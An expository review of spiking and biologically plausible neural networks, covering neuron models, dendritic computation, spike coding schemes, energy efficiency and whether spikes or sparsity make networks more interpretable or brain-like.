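# Spiking and biologically plausible neural networks: what has been shown about interpretability and brain-like computation

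## The three claims and the networks they are made about

Artificial neural networks take their name and their oldest ideas from the nervous system, but the ones in everyday use resemble it only loosely. A smaller family resembles it more closely. The best known are spiking neural networks, whose units accumulate input over time and send a brief all-or-nothing pulse, called a spike, when the total crosses a threshold. Others learn by rules that a real nerve cell could follow, keep most of their units silent, or copy their wiring from an animal. A model's biological plausibility is the extent to which real nervous systems could have its parts and rules.

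Advocates of these networks make three claims: that the networks are easier to understand, that they compute as a brain does, and that they compute better or with fewer resources. Any one of these claims could be true of a network without the other two being true.

### A nerve cell and an artificial unit

A typical nerve cell, or neuron, has three working parts, which Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues describe in *Neuronal Dynamics* as an input device, a central processor and an output device. Branching fibres called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and the cell body, or soma, combines them. If the combined input passes a threshold, the neuron sends a signal along a long fibre, the axon, to other cells, often more than 10,000 of them. The junction between two neurons is called a synapse. At the most common kind, the sending cell releases a chemical into a tiny gap. The chemical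 opens channels in the receiving cell, and ions flowing through them change its voltage.

At rest, the inside of a neuron sits at about −65 millivolts relative to the outside. One incoming spike at an excitatory synapse raises that voltage by about 1 millivolt, and the rise then fades. The neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold 20 to 30 millivolts above rest, which takes some 20 to 50 spikes arriving within a short window. Inhibitory synapses lower the voltage. The neuron's own spike is a pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one or two milliseconds, and for a moment afterwards the neuron cannot fire again. A neuron's spikes all look alike, so they carry information in their number and timing rather than their shape.

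An artificial unit of the ordinary kind does much less. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve:

output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ), where, for example, σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)).

An ordinary network consists of units that pass graded numbers to one another. For example, a unit with inputs 2 and 0.5 and weights 0.5 and −1 has a weighted sum of 0.5, which a sigmoid function turns into an output of about 0.62. In biological terms, this output is usually interpreted as a firing rate, the number of spikes a neuron sends per second, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

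This reading leaves out several properties of biological neurons. The unit has no voltage that builds up and drains away, so it keeps no trace of recent inputs. Engineers can add memory by connecting units in loops, but each unit still has none of its own. The time at which a signal arrives also has no effect on the unit. A weight can change from positive to negative during training, whereas a biological synapse is thought to stay excitatory or inhibitory.

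### What the biological models put back

Modellers have restored the missing biology piece by piece.

- Spikes over time. The network processes each input over a number of discrete moments, the time steps (T), and at each one a unit sends either a 1 or a 0. The standard unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage rises with input, decays with time and resets after a spike.
- Richer neurons. Some models add a threshold that climbs after recent firing, or dendrites that do some computing of their own before the signal reaches the soma.
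- Local learning. Ordinary networks learn by backpropagation, which measures the error at the output and works backwards through every layer to find how each weight contributed. A local learning rule changes a connection using only signals available at that connection.
- Sparse activity. Only a small share of the units respond to any given input.
- Wiring from animals. A connectome, a map of the neurons of a nervous system and the connections between them, fixes which unit talks to which.

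A network can have one of these features without the others. Engineers train many spiking networks with a form of backpropagation, and an ordinary network can have sparse activity without spikes. *Sustainable AI* (2025), a paper on the mathematics of spiking networks, treats it as an open question whether spikes alone can deliver the benefits people expect from biology, or whether models must first capture more of the biology.

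Since the field began, models of neurons have had to balance simplicity against biological accuracy. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, assumed that a neuron either fires or does not, that it fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active at nearly the same time, and that any active inhibitory synapse stops it. From this they showed that networks of neurons can carry out the operations of logic, but they wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current*, instead worked from measurements of the current through the membrane of the squid's giant nerve fibre, and their equations account quantitatively for how a pulse starts and travels. The integrate-and-fire model, which keeps the voltage and the threshold but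 drops the membrane chemistry, is older than both, dating back to work by Louis Lapicque in 1907. Maass (1997), in *Networks of Spiking Neurons*, sorted network models into three generations: threshold units with yes-or-no outputs, units with graded outputs, and spiking neurons. His case for the "third generation" rested partly on speed. People can classify an image in about 100 milliseconds, during which the signal passes at least ten synaptic stages, yet the neurons involved usually fire fewer than 100 times a second, so sampling one neuron's firing rate would take 20 to 30 milliseconds. He argued that fast vision must therefore use the timing of spikes. Spiking neurons have not replaced the second generation, whose units make up today's large language models.

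### Who makes each claim, and what would support it

The claim that spiking networks are useful comes mostly from neuromorphic engineers, who design processors for them with memory beside the computing units. These engineers mainly want to save energy. A silent unit sends no signal, so the chip does no additions for it. *The Promise of Spiking Neural Networks for Ubiquitous Computing* (2025), a survey, makes the standard claim that sparse spikes make these networks highly energy-efficient. *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026) puts the theoretical gain over conventional processors at orders of magnitude, provided that activity stays very sparse. But the most common way to get an answer from a spiking network is to count its output spikes, and according to *Hyperdimensional Decoding of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), this takes so much spiking that the network sometimes needs more energy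 than an equivalent ordinary one.

The same claim has a mathematical form. Maass proved that a single spiking neuron can detect whether any two numbers in a list are equal, a task for which an ordinary network needs hundreds of units. Each number determines when one spike arrives. Pulses that coincide add up past the neuron's threshold, while scattered ones fade before they can. In a more lifelike variant, the neuron must fire when six pulses coincide in the right places. A neuron with 10,000 synapses can plausibly do this, whereas an ordinary network needs at least 1,663 units between input and output. Maass also showed that a small spiking network can compute whatever a small ordinary network can, so in principle switching loses no computational ability. But he chose functions that suit spiking neurons, and his theorems leave open how much of speech or vision is like them and whether any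 training method would find such solutions. The practical test is whether, on a shared task, a spiking network can match the accuracy of an equally carefully tuned ordinary network using less energy, or exceed it using the same energy.

Neuroscientists make the claim of brain-likeness because they want models that explain the brain. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) argue that spikes alone do not make a network brain-like. They treat biological plausibility, similar behaviour and similar internal activity as separate goals, and they observe that spiking networks, though more plausible than typical ones, often predict neural responses or behaviour poorly. Some other features borrowed from biology have brought models closer to human behaviour or to recorded brain activity. Under their standard, a model passes when its behaviour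 and its internal activity differ from an animal's by no more than one animal differs from another. Researchers therefore have to measure brain-likeness after building a network, and an ordinary network may have more of it than a spiking one.

Interpretability, finally, is how well people can explain what a network's parts do and use that to predict or change its behaviour. Safety researchers have the strongest interest in it, because they want people to be able to inspect systems before trusting them. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) set out a roadmap of eight ways neuroscience might help. They note that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, cope well with unfamiliar situations and can cooperate. They propose borrowing selected human properties while leaving out others, such as prejudice and the tendency to wage war. Interpretability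 falls under "assurance", which means checking that a system works as intended. Here they propose applying the methods of neuroscience to existing AI systems and bringing methods back to neuroscience. They also discuss a separate proposal to reproduce the human mind by simulating brains in detail from connectomes and recordings, which they expect to be many years away if pursued alone. Neither proposal depends on spiking networks being easier to interpret, so the roadmap gives that idea little support.

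Some engineers do claim that their own spiking networks are interpretable. *Threshold-Based Spiking Neural Networks for Event-Driven Status Update Systems* (2026) presents a small controller with an "interpretable parametrisation". The controller has to learn a rule of the form "act once this quantity passes a threshold", and a spiking neuron already has a threshold, so the trained parameter can be read directly as the rule. This argument is fair for this problem, but it carries over only to problems whose solutions have the same form. By contrast, *The Neural Division of Labor* describes interpretation as "exceedingly difficult" because the state of spiking units changes over time. It instead bases its claim to greater transparency on dividing the network into separate experts whose contributions a person can tell apart.

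### The matched control

A team might train a spiking network in which few units are active at once, compare it with an ordinary network in which most units are active, and find that people can describe the spiking network's units more accurately. Sparse activity alone could explain this result, because a unit that rarely responds has fewer chances to respond to unrelated things. To find out whether the spikes contributed, the team needs a matched control, which is a network with the same size, training and data that lacks only the biological feature under test. Here that would be an ordinary network with equally sparse activity. If people can describe its units just as accurately, the spikes did not make the network easier to interpret, though they may still save energy.

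There is good reason to suspect sparsity. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, ran this kind of comparison without spikes, using small language models trained on children's stories. In one model, each layer's main processing block had 8,192 units, and only the eight most active could pass on a signal at each step. To score readability, they had a second language model describe a unit from the passages that activated it most, then use only that description to guess which of 20 new passages would activate it. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the sparse model scored 0.866. A dense model of the same width, trained on the same data in the same order, scored 0.667, so width does not explain the gain. A smaller dense model that predicted text as well as the sparse one scored 0.605, so the gain did not come from poorer predictions either.

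The gap is large, although these were five-layer models of simple stories and the score measures only whether a description fits a unit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the finding to single connections. In networks trained with most weights forced to zero, a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense networks. Claims that spikes make a sparse network interpretable therefore need evidence that spikes add something beyond sparsity.

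### Two strengths of interpretability

People who call a network interpretable may mean either of two different things. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate them by the question the researcher asks. One question is why the model made a particular decision. Researchers usually answer it by marking the inputs that mattered, for instance by colouring the pixels that pushed an image towards the label "dog". For spiking networks, they have built Spike Activation Maps, which produce such pictures from the intervals between a unit's spikes. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026), which reviews this work, also looks inside the network for neurons in neighbouring layers whose activity rises and falls together.

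The stronger question is how the model solves a whole class of problems. Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps for answering it: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. They count a mechanism as understood when knowing it lets people predict the network's behaviour, even on new inputs, or achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling the network. A heat map does not meet this standard, and neither does a correlation between two neurons, since a third neuron might drive both. Researchers have to intervene on the network, usually by ablation, which means removing or silencing a part to see what behaviour the network loses.

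*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the stronger kind. The OpenAI researchers trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, up to about 999 in every 1,000. For each of 20 small tasks, they then searched for the smallest set of parts, a circuit, that could still do the task. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and its circuit has twelve parts and nine connections. An early layer forms two signals, one that is present at any quotation mark and one that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

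Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by intervening on the model. When they froze everything outside a circuit at its average value, the model still did the task. When they froze only the circuit, performance collapsed. They put another circuit to a harder test by using it to predict an error. This circuit judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the average and make the model misjudge the depth. Long lists did cause this error, including in dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, sparser models were easier to interpret but predicted code less well, and the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

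## How a model neuron produces a spike

Taking a network apart piece by piece, as Gao and colleagues did, requires knowing what a single unit does with its input. One line of arithmetic describes an ordinary unit, but what a spiking unit does depends on which model of a nerve cell the designer chose. The common models range from four coupled equations down to one.

### From ion channels to a leaky voltage

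The model that Hodgkin and Huxley built from their squid measurements treats the membrane as an electrical circuit. The membrane stores charge, and three currents cross it: sodium, potassium and a leak. The voltage V changes according to

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L).

Here C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and I is the input current. Each g is the maximum conductance of one kind of channel, and each E is the voltage at which that channel's current is zero. The variables m, h and n are the fractions of the channels' gates that are open. Each follows its own equation of the form dx/dt = α(V)(1 − x) − β(V)x, where x is m, h or n. The rates α, at which closed gates open, and β, at which open gates close, both depend on the voltage V.

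These four equations produce a spike without an explicit threshold. Input raises V, which opens the fast m gates. Sodium flows in and raises V further, which opens more m gates, so V rises rapidly. Within about a millisecond, the slower h gates shut off the sodium and the n gates let potassium out, which brings V back down below rest. The cell is harder to fire again until the h gates reopen.

The adaptive exponential model, or AdEx, keeps the runaway upswing and discards the separate channels. It has two equations:

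C dV/dt = −g_L (V − E_L) + g_L Δ exp((V − V_T)/Δ) − w + I

τ_w dw/dt = a(V − E_L) − w.

The exponential term represents the sodium channels. It is tiny below V_T and grows rapidly above it. Once V passes a cut-off, the simulation records a spike, resets V to a fixed value and adds a constant b to w, which combines all the slow currents that oppose firing. Under steady input, the intervals between spikes therefore grow until w decays between spikes by as much as each spike adds. Neuroscientists call this slowing adaptation, and many cortical cells show it. Because the model has no potassium channels, it can no longer predict the effect of, say, a drug that blocks them.

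Izhikevich's model replaces the exponential with a square, which a computer evaluates more cheaply:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u).

When v reaches 30 mV, it resets to c, and u rises by d. The parameters a, b, c and d determine how the cell fires. *An Optimization Framework for Automated Assessment of Biological Plausibility of Spiking Neurons* (Nitzsche, Ionita and colleagues, 2026) lists settings for many kinds of firing. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.2, the cell spikes steadily when c = −65 and d = 6, and fires in bursts when c = −50 and d = 2. In the bursting case, v resets to a level close to where it can spike again, and each spike adds only a little to u, so the cell spikes several times before u has grown enough to stop it.

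The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron drops both the upswing and the second variable. Rudnicka, Szczepanski and Pregowska (2025), in *Impact of Neuron Models on Spiking Neural Networks performance*, give its one equation, which reads as follows with the resting voltage written out:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I.

The time constant τ sets how fast the voltage leaks away, and the resistance R sets how far a given current can push it.

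A model neuron might have a time constant of 20 ms, a resistance of 10 megaohms, a resting and reset voltage of −70 mV and a threshold of −55 mV. A steady input of 2 nanoamperes pushes its voltage towards −50 mV, which is 10 × 2 = 20 mV above rest. The voltage follows V(t) = −70 + 20(1 − e^(−t/20)), with t in milliseconds, and passes −62.1 mV after 10 ms and −57.4 mV after 20 ms. It reaches the threshold when e^(−t/20) = 1/4, so t = 20 × ln 4, or about 28 ms. The neuron then spikes, resets and starts again, which gives about 36 spikes per second. With 1.4 nanoamperes, the voltage levels off at −56 mV and the neuron never spikes. It fires only if the current exceeds 1.5 nanoamperes.

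The leak also makes the unit sensitive to timing, which Maass's proofs relied on. A 2-nanoampere pulse lasting 20 ms raises the voltage to −57.4 mV, short of the threshold. If a second identical pulse begins 5 ms after the first ends, enough voltage remains for the unit to fire. If it begins 20 ms after, the voltage peaks at about −55.7 mV and the unit doesn't fire. In a network that runs in steps of 1 ms, the unit multiplies its voltage above rest by 0.95 at each step, adds the new input and compares the result with the threshold.

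Under a steady input, however, the interval between spikes is always 28 ms. Each spike resets the unit's only variable, so nothing carries over to the next spike, and the unit can neither adapt nor burst.

### How researchers judge a single neuron's realism

One test of a neuron model is to fit it to recordings from a real cell and measure how well it predicts spikes left out of the fitting. Jolivet and colleagues ran this test as a yearly competition, in which entrants predicted the spike times and firing rates of cortical neurons recorded in dishes and in living animals. Nitzsche and colleagues point out that a model's score reflects only a few specific situations, and that the fitting may tune the model to those situations alone.

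Izhikevich listed 20 behaviours that real neurons show and asked which of them a model can reproduce with some choice of settings. Under a constant current, for example, a cell may fire steadily, fire once and fall silent, adapt or burst. A cell may also stay quiet under a slowly rising current but fire in response to a weaker current that rises quickly. Some cells respond only to pulses at their own preferred rhythm, and others fire when an inhibitory input ends.

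Checking a model against the list used to take mathematical analysis and much adjustment by hand. The framework by Nitzsche and colleagues automates this by giving each behaviour a score that is lowest when the behaviour appears, then trying settings until the score stops falling. For steady firing, the score is the variance of the gaps between spikes, which is zero when all gaps are equal. A unit that fired at every moment would also score zero, so a penalty rules out very short gaps. With this method, the AdEx and Izhikevich models produced all 20 patterns. The leaky integrate-and-fire unit produced three: steady firing, a rate that rises with the input, and the adding up of closely spaced pulses.

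The count has limits as a measure of realism. A failed search does not prove that a pattern is impossible, and people still had to narrow the ranges of settings before the search. The count also measures only behaviour, not mechanism. The team designed a unit that accumulates the square of its input and has a threshold rule with no clear biological interpretation, and it produced 11 patterns, far more than the leaky unit. For three patterns, the successful AdEx settings give the adaptation variable a negative time constant, so it tends to grow where a real current would fade. The framework also deliberately leaves out dendrites.

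### Dendrites

All the models so far treat the cell as a single point that receives every input. In a real cortical neuron, thousands of synapses are spread over branching dendrites, and an input's effect depends on its neighbours. Much of this dependence comes from NMDA receptors, channels that pass current only when they have bound the transmitter and the voltage around them is already raised. A synapse with these receptors therefore has a stronger effect if nearby synapses have just been active, and a cluster of active synapses can trigger a local spike within one branch.

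To gauge how much this adds, Beniaguev, Segev and London asked how large an ordinary network must be to copy one cell in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020). They used a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with 12 kinds of ion channel in each compartment of its dendrites. They fed it random input spikes and trained networks to predict its voltage and output spikes at each millisecond.

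A network with a single hidden unit could reproduce a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Reproducing the simulated pyramidal cell took seven layers of 128 channels each. That network explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. It also had a 99.1% chance of rating a random millisecond with a spike as more spike-like than a random millisecond without one, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers removed the NMDA channels from the simulation, one hidden layer of 128 units did equally well. The NMDA channels therefore account for most of the depth, and the cell's other mechanisms account for why it still needed 128 hidden units instead of one. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the later version of the study, puts the depth at five to eight layers.

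Beniaguev and colleagues call their network's size an upper bound, because a smaller network may exist that their training did not find, so the common summary "a neuron is a deep network" claims too much. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a smaller model, a unit with several leaky memories and branch-like inputs. It matches the spikes of a detailed layer 5 cell with a few thousand parameters, where the earlier approach took millions. The earlier result also provides little evidence about what a cell can learn. Learning in a cell can adjust the synapses, which correspond to the network's input layer, while the deeper layers stand for fixed biophysics. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest training a simulated neuron to recognise handwritten digits, which would test its abilities directly, but they did not do it.

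The spike score is also less demanding than it looks. The simulated cell fired about once a second, so there were about 999 empty milliseconds for each one with a spike. Beniaguev and colleagues set their cut-off to allow false alarms in 0.2% of the empty milliseconds, or about two for every real spike. A prediction one millisecond late counts as a false alarm although it is nearly right, so they also compared the overall timing of the two spike trains. In *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023) showed that dendritic spikes clearly improved predictions of when a simulated hippocampal cell would fire, but that this kind of score could not detect the improvement.

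Kim and colleagues also found that the number of layers needed to model a neuron depends on what the model must reproduce. Two layers of simple units explained 96% of the variation in their cell's voltage below the firing threshold, about as much as deep networks did. The errors clustered at the small jolts that dendritic sodium spikes send to the cell body, which strongly influence when the cell fires. Simple units could not reproduce these jolts because their output is a fixed function of their input, so a lasting input produces a lasting response, whereas a dendritic spike is brief. Units with an internal memory more than doubled the accuracy on that part of the signal.

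*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of a given size copy a model of a human cell less accurately than a model of the corresponding rat cell. The review attributes this to the human cell's larger, more branched dendrites and steeper NMDA effects. All these experiments fitted networks to simulations, so any errors in the simulations carry over to the results. They still show that the integrate-and-fire unit leaves out most of what a detailed cortical neuron model does with its input.

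### Whether richer units make better networks

Engineers can put the missing features back and measure the effect on a task. The simplest addition is variety in the time constants. After 20 ms without input, a leaky unit with a time constant of 5 ms retains 2% of its voltage above rest, and one with 100 ms retains 82%, so a network that has both can follow quick changes and also remember slow ones. *SiLIF* (2025) reports that performance falls by more than 6% when all units must share one timescale setting. The comparison is a good one because the team searched for the best training settings separately for each reduced version. However, it tests the effect of varied timescales, not of spikes. The unit's treatment of time comes from structured state space models, a family of non-spiking sequence networks, so the benefit is not specific to spiking networks.

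*Neuronal Self-Adaptation Enhances Capacity and Robustness of Representation in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) tests adaptation by adding two currents modelled on potassium channels to the leaky unit. Removing the current that tracks recent spikes and adjusts the reset lowered accuracy on every dataset tested, and lowered it more than removing the current that damps incoming signals did. This ablation shows which part of the new unit is useful, but not whether an ordinary network would have done as well.

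Adding dendrites to a model neuron usually also makes it larger, so it is hard to tell which change improves performance. *Dendritic Resonate-and-Fire Neuron for Effective and Efficient Long Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes a neuron in which each branch responds to its own range of frequencies. Going from one branch to 16 raised accuracy from 80.3% to 85.1% on images read as a sequence, and from 55.2% to 60.3% on a test with nested lists of operations. Most of the gain came from the first eight branches. Each branch also gives the neuron another memory, so the gain could come from the extra capacity as much as from the dendritic structure.

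Two studies of non-spiking networks compared models of equal size and reached different conclusions about branching depth. *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026) compared networks of branching units with ordinary networks that had the same number of parameters, on a task that depended on how inputs vary together. Networks whose units had a single level of branches did about as well as the ordinary networks. Networks whose units had a full tree of branches did better than all the others until the networks were large enough for accuracy to level off.

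In *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026) found no such gain on photographs. They arranged 120 compartments per neuron in one, two, three or four levels, keeping the number of connections and parameters the same. On clean images, deeper trees did slightly worse. Spreading a limited number of inputs over branches helped when the network had few neurons, but the advantage over branchless neurons shrank as the network grew. The team did not tune the branchless networks separately, so the comparison may favor the branched ones. When strong noise corrupted the images, the branchless neurons did clearly better, apparently because they add up more inputs before applying their curve, which averages out the noise. Regrouping a neuron's 6,000 connections into two compartments instead of 120 recovered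 13.9 percentage points under noise in one version of the network.

A network with a fixed number of parameters can have many simple units or fewer complex ones. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, measured this trade-off with the unit from *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, whose complexity can be adjusted. Their networks had to add two spoken digits or predict the next character of Wikipedia text. The best networks had an intermediate number of units of intermediate complexity, and the optimum was sharper when units sent all-or-nothing spikes. On the text task, quadrupling the number of parameters moved the optimum from 512 units with 15 memories each to 1,024 units with 25. This is some of the better evidence that very simple units are not always the best use of parameters. However, the units send graded numbers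 by default, and the paper reports a similar trade-off in transformers, so the result may have little to do with biology in particular.

### A dendrite that runs a learning algorithm

*Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (Shen, Wu and Chen, 2026) makes the boldest claim for a dendritic spiking unit. In-context learning means picking up a new task from examples in the input, without changing any connection. In the main test, each problem has a hidden list of d numbers that turn an input into an answer. The network sees 2d worked examples and must then answer a new case. Shen and colleagues report R², the share of the variation in the answers that the network predicts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

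A plain leaky unit's single voltage leaves it little room to store a list of numbers. The new design adds a dendritic compartment that spikes do not reset and that holds a list of 384 graded values, u. For each example x with answer y, the compartment produces a prediction ŷ and corrects itself:

u(t+1) = α u(t) + γ (y − ŷ) W x.

The correction is proportional to the error, a learning rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. The step size is γ, the weights W are fixed after training, and α is slightly below 1 so that old estimates fade slowly. The designers thus built a suitable method into the unit, and training only had to tune it.

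With 20 hidden numbers, the dendritic network reached an R² of 0.820. Plain leaky units scored 0.086 in the headline comparison, but they had 10,000 training steps and the dendritic network had 50,000. With equal training, the leaky units reached 0.635. The dendritic network still did better, and its advantage grew with difficulty. At 40 hidden numbers, it scored 0.787 and the leaky units scored 0.035. Ordinary transformers scored 0.999 at 20 but failed to learn the task at 40. Shen and colleagues wrote simplified versions of all the rival networks themselves and describe those scores as lower bounds, so the transformers' failure at 40 may reflect the training as much as the architecture.

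The study also includes a matched control with the same compartments and number of parameters but graded outputs instead of spikes, which scored 0.833 at 20 hidden numbers. The spikes therefore contributed nothing to accuracy, though they may save energy on suitable chips. The compartment that does the learning never spikes. When the hidden rule was a small neural network, which the built-in method does not fit, a two-layer version of the dendritic network scored 0.568, compared with 0.582 for a spiking transformer and 0.322 for the plain leaky units.

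None of the gains in these experiments required a unit that reproduces more of Izhikevich's firing patterns. Rudnicka and colleagues compared leaky units with two alternatives, including one with random synaptic failures, on artificial spike sequences. They found that accuracy depended on the combination of unit, network size and learning rule. A unit's realism and a network's usefulness are separate properties that need separate tests. Nitzsche and colleagues built their framework partly so that others could check whether networks with more realistic units are more useful, but they leave the question open.

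## What spikes can encode, and when a spiking network equals a low-precision ordinary one

Whatever the neuron model, a unit outputs a sequence of 1s and 0s, so it has to turn any number it sends into such a sequence. Researchers call the rule for doing this a spike code. The code determines how many different values a unit can send in a given number of time steps and how much the network differs from an ordinary one.

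### Four codes for one value

Suppose a pixel has brightness 5 on a scale from 0 to 7.

Under a rate code, the pixel's input unit spikes at any 5 of 7 time steps. Only the number of spikes matters, so the rows 1111100 and 0110111 mean the same thing. With T steps, the unit can send T + 1 values, from 0 to T. Losing a spike only turns a 5 into a 4, but the code wastes most of the available patterns. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Tradeoff Between Temporal Encoding and Nonlinear Computation*, point out that four steps allow 16 patterns but only five spike counts.

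A time-to-first-spike code uses at most one spike, which arrives earlier for larger values. *Hybrid Temporal-8-Bit Spike Coding for Spiking Neural Network Surrogate Training* (2025) uses a version in which the spike time falls linearly as brightness rises. With seven steps, brightness 7 produces a spike at step 1, brightness 5 at step 3 and brightness 1 at step 7, while brightness 0 produces none. Like counting, the code has T + 1 values over T steps, but it represents brightness 5 with one spike instead of five. Zhao, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*, built versions of the language models BERT and GPT-2 this way. This was difficult because parts of a language model multiply or divide two varying signals, whereas a connection multiplies one signal by a fixed weight. Their versions do about as well as the originals on language understanding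 but are worse at predicting text. A related scheme, the rank-order code, uses only the order in which a group of neurons fires.

A phase code gives each time step a value according to its position in a repeating cycle. In a brain, the cycle would be a rhythm in the background activity. Engineers usually use powers of two as the values. If three steps are worth 4, 2 and 1, a brightness of 5 becomes 101. The unit spikes at the first step because 5 is at least 4, which leaves 1. It stays silent at the second step because 1 is less than 2, then spikes at the last. T steps can carry 2^T values, so seven steps can carry 128, compared with 8 if only the number of spikes matters.

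The extra capacity has drawbacks. Losing the spike at the first step turns a 5 into a 1. The unit must also receive all its input before the first step, whereas a nerve cell fires while its input is still arriving. Representing negative numbers also uses up capacity. Liu and colleagues reserve half of their steps for positive values and half for negative ones, so four steps carry seven values, from −3 to 3.

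Direct coding feeds the input to the network as a graded number, repeated at every step. If a unit with a threshold of 1 receives 5/7 at each of seven steps, and subtracts 1 from its voltage whenever it fires, it spikes at steps 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7. Its output is therefore a rate code, with five spikes in seven steps representing 5/7. The first layer still has to multiply graded numbers by weights, as an ordinary network does. For a still image, the extra steps add no information about the input, but they let the units represent it more finely.

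### A spike count is a rounded number

That last example suggests that a unit which counts spikes is rounding. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* for a unit whose voltage starts at zero, does not leak, and drops by the threshold after each spike instead of resetting to zero. If the net input at every step is at least zero and below the threshold, an ordinary unit whose outputs have log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up to a whole number, can produce exactly the same output levels.

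With T = 7, a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.4 per step, the spiking unit behaves as follows.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage after the input | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Spike | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voltage carried forward | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The spiking unit spikes twice in seven steps, so its output is 2/7. The ordinary unit gets the same answer in one pass. It multiplies the input, 0.4, by 7 to get 2.8, rounds down to 2 and divides by 7. Its eight possible outputs, from 0/7 to 7/7, fit in 3 bits.

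The proof is a matter of bookkeeping. Every input adds to the voltage, and every spike removes exactly one threshold's worth. At the end, therefore,

leftover voltage = total input − threshold × number of spikes.

The conditions keep the leftover between zero and the threshold. The voltage is below the threshold before each step and the input adds less than the threshold, so the sum is less than twice the threshold and one subtraction brings it back below the threshold. The number of spikes is therefore the total input divided by the threshold, rounded down, regardless of when the input arrived. In the example, 2.8 − 2 leaves 0.8.

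Read strictly, the conditions require an input below the threshold, so the unit cannot fire at step 1 and its count stops at 6, one short of the top level. The proof still works if the input may equal the threshold, which makes a count of 7 possible. Rounding down also introduces an error, since an input of 0.4 gives 2/7 when 3/7 is closer. If the voltage starts at half the threshold, the unit spikes a third time at step 7 and gives the closer value. An ordinary unit can make the same correction by rounding to the nearest level.

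The match is looser when log₂(T + 1) is not a whole number. For example, eight steps give nine levels, which need 4 bits, but 4 bits can represent 16 levels, so the ordinary network has seven more levels than the spiking one.

Real layers often break the conditions, mainly because many of their weights are negative. Suppose a unit with a threshold of 1 receives 0.8, 0.8, −0.8 and −0.8. It fires at step 2, although its total input is zero. If the negative inputs come first, it never fires. A large input that arrives late can cause too few spikes. An input of 3 at the last step produces one spike, because the unit can fire only once per step, while the same input at the first of four steps would produce three. Yan and colleagues argue that such deviations generally lower the unit's precision and do not raise it, though their written proof covers only the case of too much leftover voltage. If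 the unit's output is read as a spike count, the conclusion holds anyway, because a count over T steps can take at most T + 1 values.

In practice the two kinds of network stay close, even though errors could build up from layer to layer. Yan and colleagues compared matched pairs of language models on a test of sentiment in film reviews. The spiking versions scored within 0.3 percentage points of the ordinary ones at 3, 7 and 15 steps, but were 1.7 points behind at a single step.

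An earlier paper, *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), pairs T time steps with T bits rather than log₂(T + 1). The two results are compatible because Shen, Zhao and colleagues give each step a place value, as in a phase code, and measure how much work the hardware does. Sending 1-bit spikes over four steps and sending a single 4-bit number both involve four bits per connection, so the paper multiplies the number of steps by the bits per spike and the bits per weight to get a "bit budget". *Towards Efficient and Accurate Spiking Neural Networks via Adaptive Bit Allocation* (Yao et al., 2025) likewise treats the number of steps as a special kind of bit width. A network read by counting spikes handles T bits per connection but gets only log₂(T + 1) bits of precision, which puts it at a disadvantage in energy unless most of its units stay silent.

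### Language models with unrolled counts

Builders of large spiking models use this correspondence openly. *SpikeMLLM* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing language models that also accept images. It rounds each unit's output to one of L levels with standard quantization methods, treats the rounded value as a spike count, and unrolls the count into L − 1 steps of 0 or 1. Four-bit rounding gives 16 levels and takes 15 steps, and eight-bit rounding takes 255 steps. The next layer receives the same input from the spikes as from the rounded value, because adding a weight of 0.3 five times gives 1.5, the same as multiplying it by 5.

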